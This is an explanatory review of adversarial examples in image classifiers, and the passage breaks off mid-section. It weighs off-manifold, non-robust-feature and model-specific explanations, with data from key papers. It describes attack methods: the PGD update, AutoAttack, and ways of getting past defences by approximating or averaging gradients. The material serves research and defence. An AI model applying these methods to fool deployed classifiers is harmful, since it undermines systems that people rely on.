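# Adversarial examples: out-of-distribution inputs or shortcut features, and whether transformed ensembles recover the correct label

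## What an adversarial example is, and what each explanation predicts

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it while a person still sees the original class. In the best-known cases, a network labels a photograph correctly but, with high confidence, gives the wrong label to an altered copy that looks the same. The problem is older than modern neural networks. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. A decade later, researchers were surprised by how little they had to change. They still disagree about the cause, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the problem's origins mysterious.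 The disagreement matters in practice because each explanation suggests a different way to recover the correct label.

### Perturbations, budgets and robust accuracy

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

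A perturbation is a second list of 3,072 numbers that the attacker adds to the first. Researchers measure its size with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Squaring gives large changes more weight, so the L2 norm can stay small when many values change slightly. The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest size the attacker may use. For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, or eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The attacker may change all 3,072 values by that much at once, which gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. The budget stands in for the requirement that a person see no difference, and Serban and colleagues treat the choice of norm as an open question.

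An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, which is harder. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can't check every perturbation, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, and a better attack can lower it but not raise it.

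### How an attack finds the perturbation

The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the usual test. It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it:

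$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $f$ the model, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attack moves every value by a step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then brings back any value that falls outside the budget or the range from 0 to 1, and the process repeats. The attack usually begins at a random point within the budget, and careful evaluators try several starting points. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each, from three random starts, and kept the worst result for each image.

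For five test images, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attack using only gradients would seldom do much better. (They also trained networks on the attacked images, a method called adversarial training.)

Projected gradient descent can still fail badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a model is very confident in its answer. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes, one with the usual loss and one with a loss whose gradient does not vanish in this way. The third,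 FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. The model counts as fooled on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

The mixture of attacks matters because a model can withstand one and fail against another. One published CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 89.48% against the first attack in the suite and 0% against the second. Across 49 models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein proposed the suite as a minimum test for any new defence.

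### The discovery and the linear explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. They succeeded on every image they tried, and got AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

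The same team found that adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, which is called transfer. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each, and tested adversarial examples made for one network on the others. The smallest successful perturbations rarely transferred between halves. A network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9% of the perturbed images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size caused an error rate of 2.7%. For a network with a different architecture trained on the same half of the data, enlarging the perturbations raised the error rate from 26.2% to 98%.

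Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a cause that is present even in linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products to get a score, whose sign determines the class. An attacker with an L-infinity budget can change each input by at most $\epsilon$. The best attack changes every input by the full $\epsilon$, using the sign of its weight to choose the direction that pushes the score toward the wrong class. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though the change to each input stays the same size.

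Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 inputs and weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and an attacker can change each input by up to 8/255, or about 0.0314. Each input can then shift the score by only about 0.0003, but all of them together can shift it by about 0.96. That is enough to move an image's score from +0.5 to about −0.46 and change its class. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.017. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that moving each input by twice the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights turns the score into its exact negative. In this example that change is 1/30.72, slightly over the limit. Half of it, a little more than 4/255, brings the score to zero.

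Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the arithmetic on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% to 99% under a budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but the digits remain legible because MNIST images are nearly pure black and white. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step that uses the whole budget, made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test images.

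Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation. Its strict form, which says that networks are nearly linear around an image, has not held up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Many small changes to the input can still add up to a large change in the output, since a function with bends can still rise steeply.

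Linearity explains why a small perturbation can have a large effect, given the weights, but not why the weights point in the directions they do. The weights might be arbitrary in directions along which natural images never vary, they might follow real patterns in the data, or they might be an accident of one training run. The three main accounts of adversarial examples roughly correspond to these three possibilities.

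### Three accounts and their predictions

On the first account, the perturbed image is an out-of-distribution input, one that the process generating the training data would rarely or never produce. Szegedy and colleagues suggested a version of this in which adversarial examples are so improbable that they never appear in a test set, yet lie close to every image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. But Goodfellow and colleagues found wide, unbroken stretches of adversarial examples along a single direction, and *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) also cites the discovery of dense adversarial regions as evidence against this version. The broader idea has held up better. Natural images lie near a data manifold, a set with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Salvatore and colleagues estimate 10 to 20 dimensions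 for a CIFAR-10 class, out of 3,072. A perturbation chosen without regard to the manifold will almost certainly point away from it, toward inputs on which training never corrected the model.

If a classifier mislabels an adversarial image only because the image lies off the data manifold, mapping it back to the manifold should restore the correct label. The perturbation is small, so the nearest natural image should belong to the original class, and the classifier is reliable on natural images. This explanation is less useful for predicting whether a second model would make the same mistake, because the data don't determine how either model behaves off the manifold.

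Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the perturbation carries information. Ordinary images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. A classifier trained only for accuracy can improve its accuracy by using these non-robust features. The attacker adds the pattern of another class to the image, and the model responds to that pattern, which is associated with the wrong label in its training data.

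Other models trained on the same data should therefore give the same wrong class, since they could learn the same pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues found an early hint of this when they passed adversarial examples from a deep network to a simple linear one. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Transformed copies should also keep the wrong class, at least under the flips, crops and small rotations used in training, because training pushes a model towards patterns that survive them. Heavy blurring is a poorer test because the pattern is fragile by definition. Blurring might erase it, so recovering the correct label afterwards would not refute the account. Mapping the image back to the manifold may also do little to correct the label, if the mapping preserves a pattern that natural images of the wrong class contain.

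The remaining possibility is that the fault belongs to one trained model. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights, with no counterpart in the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) instead uses "bugs" for odd behaviour on inputs off the training manifold, which is closer to the first account. If the fault is a blind spot of one model, it should disappear when the image is given to a second model, even one that differs only in its random starting weights. A small shift or rotation should also undo it, by moving the image out of the blind spot.

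Goodfellow and colleagues tested this idea by averaging the outputs of twelve networks with the same design but different random seeds. Adversarial examples made against only one member still gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, so quirks of single models cannot explain most of those errors. But the perturbation budget was 0.25, and the transfer figures of Szegedy and colleagues suggest that the smallest perturbations are much more specific to their model than larger ones. Quirks may therefore account for a good share of adversarial examples at small budgets.

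Different accounts can be true of different examples, and the first two can both be true of the same example, because an image may lie off the manifold and also carry a predictive pattern. In a test of recovery, only a return to the correct label counts, because a transformation that makes the model drop one wrong class may leave it with another.

### Static and adaptive attacks

The predictions above concern static attacks, in which the attacker has already made the adversarial examples against a plain model without considering any defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and includes it in the search for adversarial examples.

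This is often easier than it sounds. Some defenders clean each image with a program that has no usable gradient. To attack such a defense, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, run the cleaner as usual to get the model's answer, then compute the gradient as if the cleaner had returned the image unchanged. This gradient is nearly right because a cleaned image resembles the original. Against random transformations, they average the gradient over many random draws. Against a vote, the attacker can raise the loss of the combined output. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their twelve networks together, the error rate was 91.1%.

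A defense therefore needs two separate tests. Recovering the correct labels under a static attack is evidence about why those examples fooled the model. It is little evidence of security, since an attacker who knows the defense can look for a different perturbation that survives it. If the defense fails under such an adaptive attack, the explanation behind it may still be right about the original examples.

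Defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which hides useful gradients from the attack without removing the adversarial examples. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke all thirteen of the later defences they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The researchers who proposed these defences had almost all tested them with adaptive attacks, but had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so a good AutoAttack score does not prove that a defence is robust. Researchers have kept proposing and breaking defences since then, and according to *Laundering AI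 Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness across the attacks that matter for deployed systems.

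## Whether perturbed inputs leave the data distribution

People who call adversarial examples out-of-distribution inputs may be making any of three claims. The density claim is that the process behind natural images would almost never produce the perturbed image. The manifold claim is that the perturbation pushes the image off the thin surface near which natural images lie. The causal claim is that the classifier gets the image wrong because the image has left that surface.

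One of these claims can be true when another is false. A photograph of a cat in a diving helmet is very improbable, but it is still a natural image and lies on the manifold. A photograph with faint random noise is off the manifold, yet classifiers usually label it correctly. Evidence that perturbed inputs are improbable or off the manifold is therefore weak evidence for the causal claim, which is the one that predicts recovery of the correct label.

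### Low probability under a generative model

Song, Kim and colleagues (2017) tested the density claim in *PixelDefend*. They used a PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each value in an image from the values before it. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the actual values gives the probability of the whole image. They ranked each image against the training images by this probability. Ordinary test images were spread fairly evenly across the ranking, while adversarial images clustered towards the low-probability end. Amich and Eshete later found that an out-of-distribution detector flagged 90% of fast-gradient-sign examples and 87% of projected-gradient-descent examples on CIFAR-10.

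The density claim therefore has good support for the usual attacks, but the same measurement should also pick up harmless changes. A PixelCNN relies on the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike. If every value in an image moves up or down at random by eight brightness levels, most of the 3,072 predictions get a little worse and their product falls a great deal. Random noise should lower the probability in much the same way as an adversarial perturbation, yet Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST that noise no larger than the perturbation rarely fools a classifier. So low probability can't be what causes the wrong answer, though it may be a good sign of tampering.

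### Attacks that leave the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found that ordinary attacks do take images off the manifold. They also searched along the manifold, using a generative model to keep each altered image a natural-looking member of its class, and found errors there too. They treated these on-manifold errors as generalization errors, like a classifier's ordinary mistakes on test images. On this view, learning the natural images better should reduce the on-manifold errors but need not reduce the off-manifold ones.

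In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed that classifiers are so fragile just off the image manifold because of the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one class to another. By analogy, the manifold is a flat sheet floating in the middle of a room, with images of cats and guacamole scattered across it. Shamir and colleagues argue that training produces a boundary that lies almost flat against the sheet, passing just below each cat and just above each bowl of guacamole, rather than forming vertical walls between them. An attacker can therefore turn a cat into guacamole with a tiny push straight down, without travelling across the sheet to the nearest guacamole.

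They also explain how training would produce this shape. The network's boundary starts in a random position. Wherever a training image is on the wrong side, training pulls the boundary towards it, and most of these pulls bring the boundary closer to the sheet. After this "clinging" phase, the boundary more slowly forms shallow dimples around the training images to get each onto its correct side. The dimples can stay shallow if the network's confidence changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the sheet. Training includes no images displaced in that direction, so the steepness doesn't reduce accuracy, but it lets a short step change the answer. On this model, the perturbations look like noise because they point at right angles to the direction in which the real guacamole images lie.

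The boundary visibly behaves this way in small synthetic examples, where the data lie on a line in a plane or on a plane in three dimensions. It reaches the data within the first few passes through the training set and then dimples. Shamir and colleagues also tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50, a standard deep network for images. The distance fell quickly at first and then fluctuated, as their model predicts. But it was already small before training began, so clinging can explain only part of why the boundary is so close to the images.

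Their main test on real images used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Its possible outputs form a surface that stands in for the manifold. They found the directions along this surface by tracking how the rebuilt image changes with each number in the code, then split each adversarial perturbation into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. On CIFAR-10, the part along the surface produced only 4% of the change in the classifier's output. They also ran attacks that could move only along the surface, and these needed perturbations several times as large to succeed.

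| Dataset | Values per image | Dimensions of the surface | Length ratio, random direction | Length ratio, adversarial perturbation | Distance needed along the surface, relative to a free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

The length ratio is the length of the whole perturbation divided by the length of its part along the surface, so a higher ratio means a more perpendicular perturbation. The ratio is about $\sqrt{n/k}$ for a random direction in $n$ dimensions and a surface of $k$ dimensions. Adversarial perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the surface, but so is almost any direction, because the surface has far fewer dimensions than the input space. The perturbations are more perpendicular than a random direction on CIFAR-10, but less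 so on MNIST and ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can sort the digits.

The last two columns nearly agree because a network is close to linear over short distances, so the distance an attack needs is inversely proportional to the length of the gradient in the directions open to it. An attack that follows the gradient therefore has to go farther along the manifold by exactly the ratio of the gradient lengths. Both experiments measure how the gradient divides between the manifold and all other directions, and it divides roughly as it would if it were unrelated to the manifold. This supports the manifold claim, but gives little support to the more specific idea that training makes the network steeper in the perpendicular directions.

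The surface is also only a rough approximation of the data manifold. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues trained the autoencoder on two classes only, planes and cars. They report an average L2 distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction, while an unrestricted attack needed a perturbation of about 0.30. (They also report a mean squared error of 0.0001, which would make the distance about 0.55, still larger than the perturbation.) The experiment can compare the directions of perturbations with the direction of the surface, but it can't determine whether an image is on the manifold with enough precision for perturbations this small.

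### Errors on the manifold

Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of photographs lies, so *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018, later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*) uses a synthetic dataset whose manifold is two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each data point lies on one of the spheres, and the classifier has to tell which. The attack rescales the point to its original radius after every gradient step, so the point never leaves the manifold and its true class never changes.

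A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, but the attack still found points it misclassified. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The data cover each sphere evenly, so the misclassified points are as probable as any others on their sphere. The density and manifold claims are therefore both false of these adversarial examples, and the causal claim can't apply to them.

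A simpler network shows how a classifier can be this accurate and still this fragile. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of 500 axes, and it classifies every point correctly only if all the coefficients lie between about 0.59 and 1. After the network was trained on a million points, more than 300 coefficients lay outside that range, yet its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. Errors are rare because a random point is spread across all the axes, so the faulty coefficients average out, but an attacker can move the point towards the few axes where the coefficients are worst. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary and the adversarial examples disappeared.

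An adversarial example can therefore lie on the data manifold. It is less clear whether this holds for photographs, because each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, while a class of photographs has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The result also depends on dimension, since Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors when they repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions.

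Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared on-manifold and ordinary attacks on real images in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. One of their on-manifold attacks changes a generative model's latent code instead of the pixels, so the result stays close to what the model can produce. They conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones, but their figures are mixed. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network's accuracy fell to 3.41% under the generative attack and 5.39% under ordinary projected gradient descent. The ordinary attack lowered accuracy more on MNIST, to 3.92% against 10.74% for the generative attack, and on ImageNet, to 0.00% against 0.26%.

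The generative attack was far stronger than the ordinary one against adversarially trained networks on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 8.51%, compared with 50.18% under the ordinary attack. The comparison is unequal, though, because the generative attack has no limit on how much the pixels may change. Training against each attack in turn gave a more useful result. A CIFAR-10 network trained on generative attacks was 26.66% accurate against them but only 3.21% accurate against ordinary ones. Training against one kind of attack did little to protect against the other, as one would expect if Stutz and colleagues are right that there are two separate problems.

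Xiao and colleagues also ran a comparison with equal limits. They sorted the directions in image space by how much the images of a class vary along them, and gave the attacker the same L2 budget in different sets of directions. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, attacks confined to the 500 directions of greatest variation left an accuracy of 12%, and attacks confined to the 500 of least variation left 22%. (For an adversarially trained network and 1,000 directions, the figures were 58.74% and 66.43%, but the paper's text attributes the lower one to the directions of least variation, contrary to its own conclusion.)

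This result fits poorly with the simplest version of the causal claim, which predicts that a network is most erratic where the data never vary. But it doesn't show that the successful attacks stayed on the manifold. Most combinations of the top 500 directions don't look like photographs, and a direction that is common across a class can still lead away from the natural images near a particular photograph. The result is therefore compatible with Shamir and colleagues' finding that attacks along the local surface have to go farther.

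### Why almost every point might lie near an error

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a theorem about the spheres that holds for any classifier whatever. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, $\mu(E)$ the share of the sphere that it covers, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. In $n$ dimensions, the largest possible average distance is approximately

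$$d(E) \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1% that number is 2.33. In 500 dimensions the average distance to an error can then be at most about 0.10, and in 50,000 dimensions about 0.01.

The reason is that nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, a property called concentration of measure. The errors would be farthest from everything else if they were gathered in a cap around one pole. But a cap that holds even 1% of the surface has to stretch almost to the equator, which brings it close to nearly every point. Gilmer and colleagues trained three different networks on the spheres and found that all of them came close to the theoretical limit, so the only way to become more robust on this dataset is to make fewer errors.

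Later theorems extended the argument. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate one by Shafahi and colleagues that covers even perfect classifiers. It assumes that the classifier assigns less than half of all possible images to the class in question, and that the probability density of the class never exceeds some number $U$. A random image of the class is then either misclassified already or within an L2 distance $\varepsilon$ of a different answer, with a probability of at least

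$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

If the class were spread evenly over the whole space of images, $U$ would be 1, and a perturbation of L2 length 1 would be enough for over 99% of images. That is well below the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 1.74.

Real classes are much less evenly spread than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed each class of three image datasets in a box aligned with its main directions of variation, and found that the volume of the box shrinks at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average volume was about $e^{-0.8n}$, where $n = 3{,}072$ is the number of dimensions. A class in so small a volume must have an enormous density, which makes the bound negative until the perturbation reaches a length of about 28, more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two images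 of pure random noise. The volumes are rough, since the researchers had to expand each class to at least 30,000 images with flips, crops and similar edits, but the bound is so far from useful that better estimates would hardly help.

So these theorems don't show that adversarial examples are inevitable for photographs. A check on MNIST by Gilmer and colleagues supports this reading. They constructed a hypothetical error set containing 1% of the digits, bounded along a direction in which digits vary a great deal, and its average distance from a digit was 6.59. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. When they placed the error set along a direction in which digits hardly vary, it contained only 0.01% of the digits but was at an average distance of 0.084. For MNIST, far more robustness is geometrically possible than ordinary training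 achieves, and errors can lie close to the data while barely reducing accuracy if they are in directions in which the data hardly vary. This is better evidence for the off-manifold account than a low probability score, because it shows how the errors could go uncorrected.

Higher dimension seems to help the attacker in practice, even if the theorems can't explain why. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained classifiers on the same photographs at resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side and measured the perturbation needed to fool 90% of the images that each network had classified correctly. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed photographs, the mean squared change fell from 0.000242 to 0.0000432 as resolution rose, or from about four brightness levels per value to fewer than two. The total L2 length rose from about 1.7 to 4.6 because there were 39 times as many values to change.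 The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues also predicts that many small changes add up. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

A result about untrained networks suggests that adversarial examples may depend more on a network's design than on its data. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a convolutional network with random weights usually has adversarial examples very close to a given input. The distance needed is typically at most a constant times the input's length divided by the square root of its number of dimensions, and one gradient step finds the example. The proof shows that the network's output is probably modest in size, that its gradient is probably not small, and that the gradient barely changes nearby. A step of fixed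 length therefore moves the output past zero, which flips the predicted class. The proof covers two-class networks with a fixed number of layers that narrow from one to the next, and with smooth activation functions, which excludes the widely used ReLU.

An untrained network has no training distribution, so an input can't leave it. It has no correct answers either, so "adversarial" here means only that a small change flips the output, and training might not preserve this sensitivity. But the theorem is consistent with what Shamir and colleagues observed, that the boundary was close to CIFAR-10 images before training started. Perhaps the fragility is already present then, and training fails to remove it.

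### How much of image space a class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues (March 2026) turn the question round. Instead of asking where the perturbed images lie, they ask which images the network would accept as members of a class. They define the perceptual manifold of a class $c$ as the set of all images that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9:

$$PM_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

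Here $D$ is the number of values in an image. To draw a sample from this set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and change it by gradient ascent until the network's probability for the class passes 0.9. They then measure how many directions the samples spread into, using the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

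$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The participation ratio equals $D$ when all the variances are equal and 1 when only one of them is above zero. A direction with little variance adds little to the ratio. A set of images with a variance of 1 in ten directions and 0.001 in the other 3,062 would have a ratio of about 17.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the participation ratio of a class was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the natural images of a class it was about 10, and a second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. The pattern held for ImageNet and for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Samples from these models' perceptual manifolds look like noise to a person. CLIP's manifolds filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a prompt of random letters gave about the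 same figure as "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues argue that this size is why adversarial examples exist. If the set of images that a network calls "cat" extends in nearly every direction, every picture of a dog must be close to it. They make the argument precise with a toy model, in which the perceptual manifold is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in the space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is

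$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}^2\right] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The difference between two random values between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/6, and each of those directions contributes that much. The second term is the distance still left in the other directions, if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. With 3,072 values per image, the first term is about 509 when $d$ is 20 and only 2 when $d$ is 3,060. In their simulation the total fell from about 500 to about 50.

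A squared distance of 50 is still much larger than the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget, which allows a squared L2 length of about 3. In the toy model, larger sets are closer, but this effect alone doesn't make them close enough for an imperceptible change to reach.

The evidence from real networks comes from Salvatore and colleagues' comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers. More robust networks tended to have classes with lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust, though the paper gives no correlation coefficient. As the participation ratio fell, the squared distance from random noise to the perceptual manifold rose from near zero to about 600. Starting from natural images gave similar but slightly shorter distances. For a few classes of the most robust networks, with participation ratios around 100, gradient ascent from noise produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer.

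How much this proves depends partly on the sampling. Gradient ascent stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9, so if a network reaches that level after a tiny change, the sample is little more than the noise it started from. Uniform noise already fills all the dimensions, and a million images of it, the number of samples used here, have a participation ratio of about 3,063, which is nearly the same as the standard network's. The measurement does show that the network will confidently classify almost any noise as a cat after a slight adjustment. But that already means the distances are short, so using the dimension to explain them is partly circular, because short distances produce a high dimension under this sampling method.

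The fixed threshold also makes the comparison between networks uneven. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images that they classify correctly, while standard ones are often above 95%. At a threshold of 0.9, a typical cat photograph therefore falls outside a robust network's "cat" manifold, and some of the fall in dimension may reflect lower confidence rather than a more accurate representation of cats. The set itself has all 3,072 dimensions whether or not the network is robust, because the network's output is continuous and any image above the threshold has a small neighbourhood of images also above it. Differences in the measured dimension therefore reflect how evenly the samples spread.

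A correlation across existing networks can't show which property causes the other. Adversarial training could raise robust accuracy and compress the perceptual manifolds as two separate effects. The correlation is also loose for individual classes. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, hardly below the standard network's. A direct test would be to train networks to have low-dimensional perceptual manifolds without showing them adversarial examples, and then attack them. None of the 18 networks was trained to have low-dimensional manifolds, so although dimension is a good marker of robustness, its causal role is still a conjecture.

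### What "out of distribution" explains

The off-manifold account explains how a network can be both accurate and fragile. The network can make large errors on inputs near the data but off the manifold without raising its test error. Being off the manifold is enough to explain why training never corrects those errors.

Much of the rest of the account is redescription, since saying that a perturbed image is off the manifold adds little to saying that someone has altered it. It doesn't explain why random noise, which is just as far off the manifold, does so little harm, or why the network is confident in its wrong answer rather than unsure. The account also has trouble explaining transfer, which Shamir and colleagues name as the main problem their model leaves open.

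In Shamir and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, about 96% of the perturbation's effect came from the part perpendicular to their surface. A method that removed that part would remove nearly all of the effect, so recovering the correct label this way wouldn't show why the network had responded to the perturbation. Shamir and colleagues associate the perpendicular directions with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, and regard the two accounts as complementary. A perturbation that points off the manifold can still carry a pattern that helps predict the label, and measuring its angle to the manifold won't show whether it does.

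## Features that predict the label but reverse under small changes

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict the label. They trained new networks on images whose main reliable link to their labels was an adversarial perturbation, then tested the networks on ordinary photographs. The networks did much better than chance, a result we would not expect if the perturbations were arbitrary changes that moved images into regions that training never corrected.

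### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number. It could measure how furry the subject looks, or it could be a weighted sum of pixel values that means nothing to a person. They consider two classes, with a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and scale every feature so that it has a mean of zero and a variance of one. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho$ above zero, if

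$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels from the data. If the two classes are equally common, this average is the correlation between the feature and the label. A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and the infimum gives the worst case for each image. A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive average correlation with the correct label on ordinary images and a negative one under attack, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

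Suppose an image of a cat or a dog consists of two numbers, one for its outline and one for its texture. The outline is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of images. The texture is much fainter, at +0.1 or −0.1, but matches the label in 99%. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.2. Scaling the texture to a variance of one multiplies it by ten, so the attacker's limit of 0.2 becomes 2.

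| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy if used alone | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 0.80 | 0.60 | 90% | 90% |
| Texture | 0.98 | −1.02 | 99% | 0% |

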